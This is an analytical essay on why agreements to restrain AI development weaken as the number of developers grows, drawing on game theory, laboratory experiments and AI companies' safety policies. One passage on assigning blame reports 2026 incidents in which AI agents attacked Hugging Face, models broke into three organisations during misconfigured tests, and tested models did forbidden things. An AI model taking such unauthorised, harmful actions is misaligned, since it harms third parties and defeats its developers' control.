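One developer's restraint loses its effect when the others are dangerous, but having many others makes little difference if each is fairly safe. In Polborn's model, a single rival with equally loose restrictions already makes one developer's caution useless, so adding a third or tenth developer doesn't reduce its effect any further.

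A catastrophe harms each developer about as much with nine rivals as with one. Adding rivals only reduces the chance that a developer's own restraint will prevent the catastrophe. For example, if a developer values a catastrophe at −100 and a pause would lower its payoff by 5, the pause is worthwhile when it reduces the risk by more than 5 percentage points. In the 20 per cent column, a pause does that with five developers but not with ten.

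### Waiting for a volunteer

Some safety work needs only one developer to do it. If one firm builds and publishes a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its overseers, every other firm can use it. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n players can volunteer, at a cost c, to produce something worth b to every player, and one volunteer is enough. Each player would rather somebody else volunteered, but would rather volunteer than go without.

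In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, each volunteers with some probability between 0 and 1, so volunteering and waiting must be equally attractive. A volunteer gets b − c for certain, while a player that waits gets b unless all the others wait too. The two options are equally attractive when the chance that all n − 1 others wait is c/b. Each player therefore waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

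| Players | Chance that a given player volunteers (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that nobody does (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that nobody does (c/b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 8% |

*Let George Do It* gives the general result that a larger group is more likely to have no volunteer. The chance of that never exceeds c/b, and most of the increase comes from the first few extra players. When c is small relative to b, someone usually volunteers even in a large group.

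The waiting is also wasteful. Each player expects to gain only b − c, the same as if it volunteered every time. If c is half of b, that is 0.5b, whereas ten players who drew lots to choose one volunteer would get 0.95b each on average.

Diekmann connected the game with diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists had studied in experiments where bystanders failed to help in an emergency. But experiments have not confirmed the prediction that larger groups fail more often. The prediction also assumes that volunteers can't save each other any effort. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes instead that the effort of volunteering falls steeply as more players volunteer. If that effort is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to get the work done.

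AI developers can also see what their rivals publish and agree on who does what. Some also benefit from volunteering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is real but worries that candidates may exaggerate to please Anthropic. If safety work helps a firm recruit, the firm gives up less by doing it and has less reason to wait for others.

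The volunteer's dilemma is a poor model of restraint itself. One firm's published test helps everyone, but one firm's pause doesn't stop the others.

### Eight people and eight mice

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) examines how people behave when they doubt that they are pivotal, meaning that the outcome depends on their own choice. In one of its group experiments, a single person could spoil the result for everyone, as a single racing developer can.

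They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students. In the individual version, a participant could take €10, in which case a healthy young mouse would die by gassing, or refuse the money and save it. In the group version, eight people made the same choice at the same time about eight mice. Anybody who took the money got €10, but if even one person did so, all eight mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, which participants learned only afterwards.)

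Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. In groups, 58.6 per cent did, and every group killed its mice. Most of the extra deaths came from the rule that all eight members had to refuse to save the mice, rather than from the change in behaviour. If people in groups had been as willing to refuse as people deciding alone, the chance of all eight refusing would still have been only 0.7 per cent.

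The change in behaviour seems to come from people's beliefs about whether they were pivotal. Someone who would pay €50 to keep the mice alive would refuse the €10 when deciding alone. In a group where the same person had a 10 per cent chance of being pivotal, refusing would be worth only 10 per cent of €50, or €5, so they would take the money. Half of the participants in groups put their chance of being pivotal at 10 per cent or less, and those who gave lower estimates were more likely to take the money. Even so, about 18 per cent of those who were certain they were not pivotal refused it.

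Falk and colleagues found a similar difference when participants chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the group's whole €120 donation. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share of selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups, but by less than one point among people deciding alone.

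In another version of the charity experiment, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Roughly a third kept the money when the donation was still possible, but about 95 per cent did so once somebody had prevented it. Only two of the 30 groups made a donation in the first round. People who went first were initially no more selfish than people deciding alone, but after seeing what the others had done, 77 per cent of them kept the money in the second round.

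### What changes between two people and four

The experiment compares one person with eight, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a pair becomes a larger group. But Falk and colleagues also estimated how much participants cared about the mice and what share would refuse regardless of the consequences. The next table applies those estimates, and the paper's condition for an equilibrium, to smaller groups, with the harm fixed at eight mice.

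| People in the group | Share who take the money in equilibrium | Chance that the mice die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% or 85% | 37% or nearly 100% |
| 4 or more | about 86% | nearly 100% |

Nine per cent of people would take the money if they were alone. With one partner, a person is pivotal about 91 per cent of the time, so a few more people are tempted, and the share settles at 11 per cent. With three partners, the chance of being pivotal starts at only 0.91³, or 75 per cent. More people then take the money, which lowers the chance for everyone else, and this continues until only the people who always refuse are still refusing. A group of three can reach either outcome, depending on what its members expect of each other.

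The exact tipping point is unreliable because it depends on estimates from 128 people and an assumed distribution of how much they cared. The estimates also describe the behaviour people would settle into after much practice. But they show how a bargain that holds between two players can fail when one or two more join, even if the newcomers are no worse than the original pair.

The collapse starts with people who would do the harm even if they were alone. Without them, nobody would have a reason to follow, and restraint could survive in a group of any size. The analogy with AI is most uncertain here, because participants lost nothing themselves when the mice died, while a developer would be among the victims of a loss of control. If every developer believed the danger was large, the first defector might never appear. But developers disagree about the danger, and one that thinks it negligible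 would race even without rivals to blame.

### When "others will do it anyway" is a good argument

Falk and colleagues use the term "replacement logic" for the reasoning in their groups that if I don't do it, somebody else will. One of their examples is Boris Johnson, who defended arms exports to Saudi Arabia as British foreign secretary in 2016 by telling Parliament that other Western countries would quickly supply the weapons instead. They also quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's former chief financial officer, who went to prison for his part in the energy company's accounting fraud. Fastow said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused to take part, but that this didn't excuse what he had done.

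As a prediction, the argument is sound if somebody else would do the same thing just as soon and at least as harmfully, and if refusing would not influence them. In the mouse experiment, the prediction was correct. Given how often people in groups took the money, any one person had about a 0.2 per cent chance of being pivotal, so most participants overestimated their influence. In the charity version, 87 uninvolved observers guessed about as high as the participants had, which suggests that the participants were not simply inventing an excuse.

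The argument is weaker for AI developers than for arms dealers. If one dealer refuses an order, another fills it, and the number of weapons stays the same. An AI developer's rivals are already building their own systems, and they don't build an additional one because a competitor stops. But they may gain its customers, investors, staff and chips, which would let them move faster. If stopping removes 2 points of risk and the rivals' gains add half a point, total risk still falls by 1.5 points. Stopping increases total risk only if the rivals add more risk than the developer removed.

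If risk depends on the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by the leader gains time until the next developer catches up, so a six-month lead allows a delay of up to six months. More developers will often mean a closer runner-up and a shorter delay, but stopping can still achieve something even if others will get there soon.

Developers also influence each other. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself to set an example of safety. If he is right, Anthropic's decision to race is part of the reason its rivals are racing, so their racing can't fully justify that decision.

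A more ambitious version of the argument is that a careful developer should stay in the race because its replacement would be worse. Johnson made this claim about other arms exporters, and Falk and colleagues comment that such claims may often be excuses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that how developers build AI matters enormously when a sizable number can build it. That is plausible, but it supports staying in the race only if the developer is more careful than the others and its caution does more good than its presence does harm by speeding them up.

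Even when the argument is correct for each player, it is a bad reason to reject an agreement. No participant could save the mice alone, but all eight together could, and Falk and colleagues estimate that the average participant would have given up about €71 to do so. A developer that honestly believes its own restraint is useless should therefore be willing to promise restraint if the others do too.

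### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written versions of the replacement argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model. If another frontier developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. A system has "High" capability if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of risk.

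Under the conditions OpenAI set, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it.

The conditions guard against the most obvious misuse of the argument, blaming a rival for something it hasn't done. They work less well against an accumulation of small steps. If ten developers each relax their safeguards enough to add half a point of risk, each can truthfully say it made little difference, although together they have added about 5 points. Staying slightly stricter than the rival also helps little if the rival has almost no safeguards, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least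 one has almost none.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI said it would continue to use and develop the *Preparedness Framework*.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It had previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to alone. Anthropic calls this a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research.

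The new policy still promises delays in two situations, both involving what Anthropic calls highly capable models, such as systems that could automate most AI research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its close competitors have strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own measures are at least as good.

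Neither promise applies if Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safety measures, and this is more likely when there are more developers. If Anthropic has five close competitors and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong measures, the chance that all of them do is only 33 per cent. A larger field also makes it harder to be clearly ahead of everyone. The policy could therefore rarely bind Anthropic in a crowded race, even if it might have done so with only one competitor.

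GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* mentions another justification for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its promises if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have read the old policy as a commitment to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post objected that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

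Anthropic revised the policy again in April 2026, adding that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the promises don't cover. This wording leaves the decision entirely to the company. The version that took effect on 8 July keeps both this addition and the condition about a significant lead.

Anthropic has since been more cautious than the policy requires. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He described the delays as costly. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reported that the company would extend the postponement in January if it was not satisfied with its progress. The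 postponement is short, but a developer that fully accepted the replacement argument would not have stopped at all.

### Blame, and finding out whose system it was

Sharing an action with others doesn't necessarily reduce the blame for it. Anyone in the mouse experiment who took the money ensured that eight mice would die, whatever the other seven participants did. Dividing the blame by the number of people treats it as a fixed amount, which is hard to defend when each person's choice was enough to cause the whole harm.

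But people in a group may still feel less to blame or expect less blame, and that can affect their behaviour. Falk and colleagues point to firing squads, in which several people shoot at once and one of them often has a blank cartridge, so nobody can be sure they killed the prisoner. In AI, the uncertainty would be about whose system caused an accident.

Incidents in 2026 suggest that it can take a while to find out whose AI caused an incident. From 11 to 13 July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating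 back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Tahiti Infos reported that Google and Meta had also disclosed cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden.

These delays had little to do with the number of developers. OpenAI needed a week to connect the attack with agents it was running itself. Even with a single developer, a misconfigured test would raise the question of whether to blame the people who trained the model or those who set up the test.

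Having more developers makes it harder for outsiders to tell who was responsible. A developer that knows it wasn't responsible can conclude that the other one was if there are only two, but if there are ten, it still has nine suspects. If the system runs on an open-weight model, the developer that published the model may have no record of what the system did, and the person who ran it could be anywhere.

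Identifying the developer responsible for an accident matters mainly when people survive it. After a complete loss of control, there may be nobody left to investigate, so the threat of blame can make developers more careful only if smaller accidents have consequences first. A developer that expects not to be identified after a minor break-in has less reason to fix the fault that caused it.

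## Why is restraint harder to enforce among many than between two?

No court can make the United States, China or their leading firms keep a promise of restraint, so the members of an agreement have to enforce it themselves. The simplest way is to threaten to race if anyone else does. This threat can work well between two players, but with more players, each member usually has less to lose if the agreement fails, and the others find it harder to punish a violator without harming themselves.

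### How the threat of racing holds two players back

In the two-player game without shared risk, a player gets 6 points if both restrain, 10 if it races alone and 4 if both race. If they play once, both race. If they play every year, each can agree to restrain until the other races, and then race forever. Under this agreement, a player that races first gains 4 points that year (10 instead of 6) and loses 2 in every later year (4 instead of 6).

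Whether abandoning restraint is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a point next year is worth today. The later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the 4-point gain if δ is 2/3 or more. If δ is 0.9, a player would lose 18 points to gain 4, so it holds back.

Restraint does not last unless each player threatens to abandon it if the other does. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies for their two-player race and found that always choosing Safe was never an equilibrium, because a rival could win by choosing Unsafe just once. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was for each player to choose Safe as long as the other did. At 10 and 60 per cent, even this conditional strategy was not an equilibrium.

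Threats can also fail between two players. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms that both start at the safety threshold will race forever, whatever they threaten, if the danger is low enough and they care little enough about the future.

### A smaller share for each member

Economists have studied this problem in industries where firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, explains why keeping prices high gets harder with more firms. Restraint in AI would protect customers rather than hurt them as high prices do, but in both cases each firm gives up a quick gain to keep a larger one that it shares with its rivals.

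Suppose n identical firms keep prices high and share a total profit of 1 each year. Each firm gets 1/n a year, which is worth 1/n × 1/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit of 1 for a year. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Firms therefore keep prices high if

1/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Firms | Each firm's share | Lowest δ that sustains high prices | Equivalent interest rate |
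|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 11% |

When ten firms split the profit equally, each has only a tenth to protect and can gain the other nine-tenths by cheating, whereas each of two firms has half to protect and half to gain.

The time it takes to notice a breach also matters, as it did for the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the discount factor δ is 0.91 if the others notice within a year, which is high enough for eleven firms to keep the arrangement going. If they take two years, δ is 0.83, which is high enough for only five. If they notice within a year but the whole competition has a 30 per cent chance of ending each year, δ falls to 0.64, which is high enough for only two. AI developers who expect somebody to win the race within a few years are in a similar position.

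### When a breach can win for good

Firms in the textbook model can always punish a breach by starting a price war the next year. In AI, a breach might give the violator such a large lead that retaliation comes too late, or cause a loss of control that ends the game for everybody.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, include both possibilities in a two-player model. They set the value of a working agreement at 1, and the value of either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Breaking the agreement then doesn't pay if

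W × (1 − p) × q < 1,

where W is the value of winning, p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the probability that whoever breaks the agreement first would win a race that doesn't. In their example, W is 1.5 and p is 0.1, so the agreement is stable as long as q is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think that good monitoring could keep it there. They also point out that states would probably rather lose to other people than to an AI, which makes a breach more tempting than the formula suggests.

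To extend the formula to more players, suppose that a violator's head start makes it twice as likely to win as any one rival. The result then depends on how W, the value of winning, changes with the number of players. If the winner takes everything that n players would have shared equally, W equals n. If players care mostly about keeping what they have, W might stay at 1.5 as more players join.

| Players | Violator's chance of winning | Danger needed for stability if W = n | Danger needed if W = 1.5 |
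|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | above 25% | any above zero |
| 5 | 33% | above 40% | none |
| 10 | 18% | above 45% | none |

If the winner takes everything, the danger needed to hold a group together rises with its size, but only slowly, and never passes 50 per cent. If winning is worth only a little more than a working agreement, extra rivals make a breach less attractive, because the violator will probably start a race that someone else wins. The textbook condition therefore poorly predicts how fast an AI agreement weakens as it grows. It also assumes that everybody sees the breach, knows who committed it and carries out the threat, which becomes less realistic with every extra member.

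### Retaliation also hurts members who complied

As Ivaldi and colleagues explain, a threat works only if it would hurt the violator enough and the others would want to carry it out. In a two-player agreement, one player can respond to a violation by racing without hurting a third party. If one of ten players breaks the agreement and another retaliates by racing, the other eight also have to live with the consequences.

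Suppose each racing developer adds an independent 2 per cent risk of loss of control per year. If one of two developers starts racing and the other retaliates by racing too, the total risk rises from 2 to about 4 per cent. With ten developers, it rises from 2 to about 18 per cent if the other nine all retaliate. They might sensibly decide to tolerate the violator instead, and a developer that expects this has little reason to fear retaliation. The problem is smaller if a single reckless developer already creates the whole risk, as in Polborn's model, because the others then add no danger by racing.

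Racing can also be a weak punishment. In the game that Pham and colleagues gave to language models, income in each round depends only on how many players choose Safe and how many choose Unsafe, so no player can target a particular rival. If one of five players chooses Unsafe, it earns 1.09 points in that round and the others lose 0.27 each. If one of those four then retaliates by also choosing Unsafe, the violator still earns 1.00 and the three remaining safe players lose 0.33 each. The retaliator goes from losing 0.27 to earning 1.00, so it would be hard to tell whether it was defending the agreement or had already wanted to leave it.

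### False alarms

Inspectors will sometimes suspect a party that has done nothing wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing power on weather simulations. The claim would look suspicious, but it could be true.

If each of n parties has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

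| Parties | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average wait for the first one | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10 years | 36% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 years | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 years | 0.6% |

If members respond to any apparent breach by racing forever, an agreement among ten innocent parties will probably collapse within two years.

They could demand stronger evidence before acting. To bring the yearly chance of a false alarm among ten parties back down to 10 per cent, they would have to cut each party's false-alarm rate from 5 to about 1 per cent. But a stricter standard misses more real violations. For example, suppose inspectors give every party a suspicion score that varies at random, and a real violation raises the score by two standard deviations on average. The stricter standard would reduce the share of violations they catch from 64 to 37 per cent.

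Members could also punish for a limited time, so that a mistake doesn't destroy the agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues mention temporary price wars as a way to keep firms in line. But firms can return to their old prices after a price war, whereas a year-long AI race leaves every developer with more capable systems, and the danger may be permanently higher.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a violator could win back trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. A party under false suspicion could do the same, and this seems a much better first response than racing. Inspections would do less to restore trust after a real breach, because finding one secret data centre makes people wonder how many others there are.

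### Leaving the punishment to somebody else

Some penalties, such as refusing to sell chips to a good customer, cost the punisher money. The victim of a breach in a two-party agreement knows that nobody else will impose the penalty, but in a larger agreement each member can hope that another will bear the cost. Diekmann analysed this problem as the volunteer's dilemma.

If a party loses half as much by punishing a violator as it gains from seeing the violator punished, a lone victim will always punish. With ten parties, there is a 46 per cent chance in Diekmann's equilibrium that none of the nine potential punishers will act. The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance who will punish.

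If racing benefits the member that does it, nobody has to volunteer to punish a violator that way. A large group may therefore be slow to impose penalties that would hurt only the violator and quick to respond by racing, which endangers everybody.

### Pairs and crowds in the laboratory

Large groups can fail to coordinate even when nobody would gain by cheating. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested this with a weakest-link game. Undergraduates in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other, and each player's pay depended on their own number and the lowest in the group. If everybody chose 7, they each earned $1.30 per round. A player who chose 1 was sure of $0.70, but a player who chose 7 got only $0.10 if somebody else chose 1.

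If each of the other players will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile when there is at least a 50 per cent chance that they all choose 7. A player in a pair therefore needs to be 50 per cent confident in one person, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be 95 per cent confident in each of 14 people.

After the third round, the lowest number was 1 in all seven large groups. The participants understood the game well enough. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 84 per cent chose 7 immediately when the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a high number. When the cost returned, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds. The researchers then put some of the same people into pairs, and 12 of the 14 pairs that stayed together settled on 7. When people got a new partner every round, their choices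 showed no clear trend, so facing the same person repeatedly seems to help.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined these results with those of later experiments on similar games. The table gives the lowest number in each group in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
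| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The largest drop in how often groups achieved the best possible outcome came between two players and three. This suggests that a bargain between two developers might not easily survive the arrival of a third, although the players had no treaty, inspectors or diplomats. Weber notes that communication helps small groups, but large ones find coordination difficult even when they can talk.

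Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, ran collusion experiments on markets of two to five firms, where participants chose how much to produce. All the firms earn more if they all limit their output, but each can earn even more by cheating and producing extra. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that pairs limited their output more than groups of four, and that more of the pairs counted as collusive. It also says that later experiments found similar patterns, though in one of them the difference between two firms and three was not significant when the players were managers.

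Practice helps pairs collude much more than it helps larger groups. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let people play for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to collude, but none of the groups of four did so permanently.

A more likely explanation than impatience is that a player in a pair can punish the rival by producing more, whereas in a group of four this also hurts two players who did nothing wrong. In theory, impatience makes collusion only slightly harder for four. In a standard market of this type, where price falls linearly with output, the lowest δ that sustains full collusion is 0.53 for two firms and 0.61 for four.

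### Groups that start small

Weber also tested whether a large group could succeed by starting as a pair. In each session, two students started the weakest-link game and ten more joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen all the earlier results, and in three they had not. Another five groups played with all 12 members from the beginning.

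The lowest number fell to 1 in all five groups that started large and in the three whose newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results. When the nine groups with informed newcomers reached 12 players, the lowest number was still 7 in three of them, 1 in another three, and 3, 4 and 5 in the rest. The sample is small, and if each group counts as one observation, the advantage of groups with informed newcomers over groups that started large is only weakly significant.

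Newcomers were a risk even in the groups that knew their history. Across all the growing groups, the lowest number fell 34 times, and 24 of those falls came when somebody joined. One group came to expect its number to drop by 1 with each new arrival, and some members lowered their choices in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let four participants decide how fast to expand their groups. All four expanded too quickly at first, and two succeeded after starting again more slowly.

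Groups can also grow by choice. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave or merge their groups in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups that achieved the best outcome, because small groups formed first and set a standard of high effort and trust.

These results favour starting an AI agreement with two members and letting others see it work before they join. But a newcomer in Weber's game wanted the same outcome as everybody else and didn't get stronger while it waited, whereas a developer outside the agreement can keep racing until it joins.

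### Penalties aimed at one violator

Members of real agreements can punish a violator without punishing everybody. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European court case, *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, over a claim that shipping companies had chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one targeted company's ships. Members of an AI agreement could stop selling chips or renting computing power to the violator. They could also share the losses from punishing it. If the punishers lose 9 points in total, a single rival has to lose all 9, but nine rivals could lose 1 each.

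Aarne and Petrie describe a proposal to build such control into the chips themselves. Each chip would contain an extra processor that enforces the agreed rules and shuts the chip down unless its software gets regular updates. A group of major states would approve each update by signing it. But if every state must sign, the most risk-tolerant state decides how strict the rules are, and a larger group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant one. Any single state could also block updates and shut down everyone's chips.

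Majority voting would avoid this, but a coalition could then write rules that disadvantage one state. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for that reason. A chip system that can be used to punish a violator can also be used against an innocent rival, and a state that foresees this may refuse to install it.

### Inspecting more parties and more sites

If every party inspects every other, two parties need 2 inspection programmes, five need 20 and ten need 90. A shared inspectorate needs only one programme per party. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such an inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its plan would limit inspections to the largest data centres and leave trial inspections until the fifth phase.

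Inspectors may also face political resistance. The same paper points out that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s had to rely on satellites, seismographs and spies. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. A broader agreement includes more governments and firms that might object.

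Whether costs rise with the number of parties depends on how the inspections work:

- **Staff from every bloc.** To oversee the production of their special chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest that one representative of each major bloc should be present at every factory at all times. Twenty factories would need 40 people on duty for two blocs and 200 for ten.
- **Duplicate security hardware.** Two blocs that don't trust each other could each add their own security processor to every chip. Aarne and Petrie think that increasing the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price would be acceptable, but that the method works best with only two blocs. At the same rate, ten blocs would add 50 per cent.
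- **Random testing.** Testing one chip in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. The cost depends on how many chips the factories make, and doesn't change when another state joins.

The difficulty of verifying data centres probably depends more on the number and size of the sites than on the number of parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require states to gather their AI chips in declared data centres. It argues that large sites would be easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. For smaller sites, the agreement's technical body could coordinate oversight of each country's efforts to gather its chips. The paper cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states have declared 97 production facilities for inspection.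 A new member would therefore add little to the verification work if it had hardly any AI data centres, but could add a lot if it had hundreds of small ones.

Hidden sites are the hardest part of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining inspections with aerial images and suppliers' records, but says inspectors would probably struggle with data centres that are underwater or protected by strong secrecy. More members mean more territory to search, but also more intelligence agencies to look for violations.

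Technology may eventually make inspections cheaper. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. An early agreement would therefore need many on-site inspectors, and each additional site would raise its cost.

Inspections can also reassure members that the others are holding back. In the two-firm model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm would stop immediately if it knew that its rival had stopped. If monitoring is too weak, both may still race until disaster strikes, but this outcome is no longer an equilibrium once monitoring exceeds a certain level. In a larger group, each developer would presumably need this reassurance about all the others.

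### Governments that answer for their own developers

A simpler way to reduce the number of parties is to make each government responsible for the developers on its territory. An agreement covering ten firms, five American and five Chinese, would then have only two parties. Each government could punish its own firms with fines or by withdrawing a licence, without starting a race. Smaller states could also act as a bloc, and Aarne and Petrie suggest giving them a joint vote on the rules for chips.

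This doesn't automatically solve the problem of false alarms. If each of the ten firms still has a 5 per cent chance of causing one each year, and its government passes every alarm on to the other side, the chance of at least one a year is still 40 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent only if national regulators resolve enough false alarms at home to bring each country's rate down to 5 per cent. The other government also has to believe a regulator that clears a suspected firm, even though the regulator might do the same to protect a national champion that had broken the rules.

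## How many must join before restraint pays?

Threats of punishment can hold an agreement together only after states have joined it, and no state has to. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that joining is the harder problem. The worst that members can do to a cheat is to give up restraint themselves, and they can do the same to a member that leaves. If this threat stops members from leaving, it will also stop them from cheating. Barrett therefore also asks how many countries would join if every member could be trusted to comply.

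### The smallest group that gains

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, starts with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, even though most would have accepted a rule requiring helmets. He then looks for the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if everyone else carries on as before.

Suppose there are ten developers. A developer that chooses restraint gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten race, they each get 0.

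| Developers that restrain | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

Four is the smallest group that gains from restraint. Its members get 0.5 each, while the six outsiders get 4 each. The outsiders are free riders, meaning they enjoy the safety produced by others' restraint but don't restrain themselves.

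The group is stable at exactly four members. If one leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves because continuing would give them −0.5 each, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth developer stays out because joining would give it 1.5 instead of the 4 it gets as an outsider. A group of five would soon shrink because any member could leave and get 4 instead of 1.5, as the other four would continue. With four members, the total gain is 26, compared with 65 if all ten developers restrained themselves.

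The smallest group that gains from restraint may have to grow as more developers enter, depending on what its members provide. Schelling contrasts a lighthouse with a whaling quota. If four shipowners can profitably share the cost of a lighthouse, they can still do so when a hundred more ships use the light. But whalers who limit their catch achieve nothing if enough others hunt freely, so newcomers have to join too.

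The number who must join can even rise faster than the number of players. In another of Schelling's examples, a harbour clogs if more than 40 ships use it at once, and owners who join a scheme use their ships only a third of the time. If there are 100 owners, 90 members are enough, because 30 of their ships and the 10 outsiders' ships make 40. If there are 120 owners, all 120 must join.

A safety test that one AI firm publishes can help everyone, just as one lighthouse helps every passing ship. A pause in development is more like a whaling quota if the firms that don't join build dangerous systems, because they can undo the benefit of the pause just as whalers outside the quota can deplete the stock.

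Schelling also points out that a pact can be too large. Once four of the ten developers have committed to restraint, four of the other six could form a second pact and get 4.5 each instead of 4, which would bring the number of developers restraining to eight. If the first pact had seven members, the remaining three would be too few to form their own, and the number would stay at seven.

### Small treaties or shallow ones

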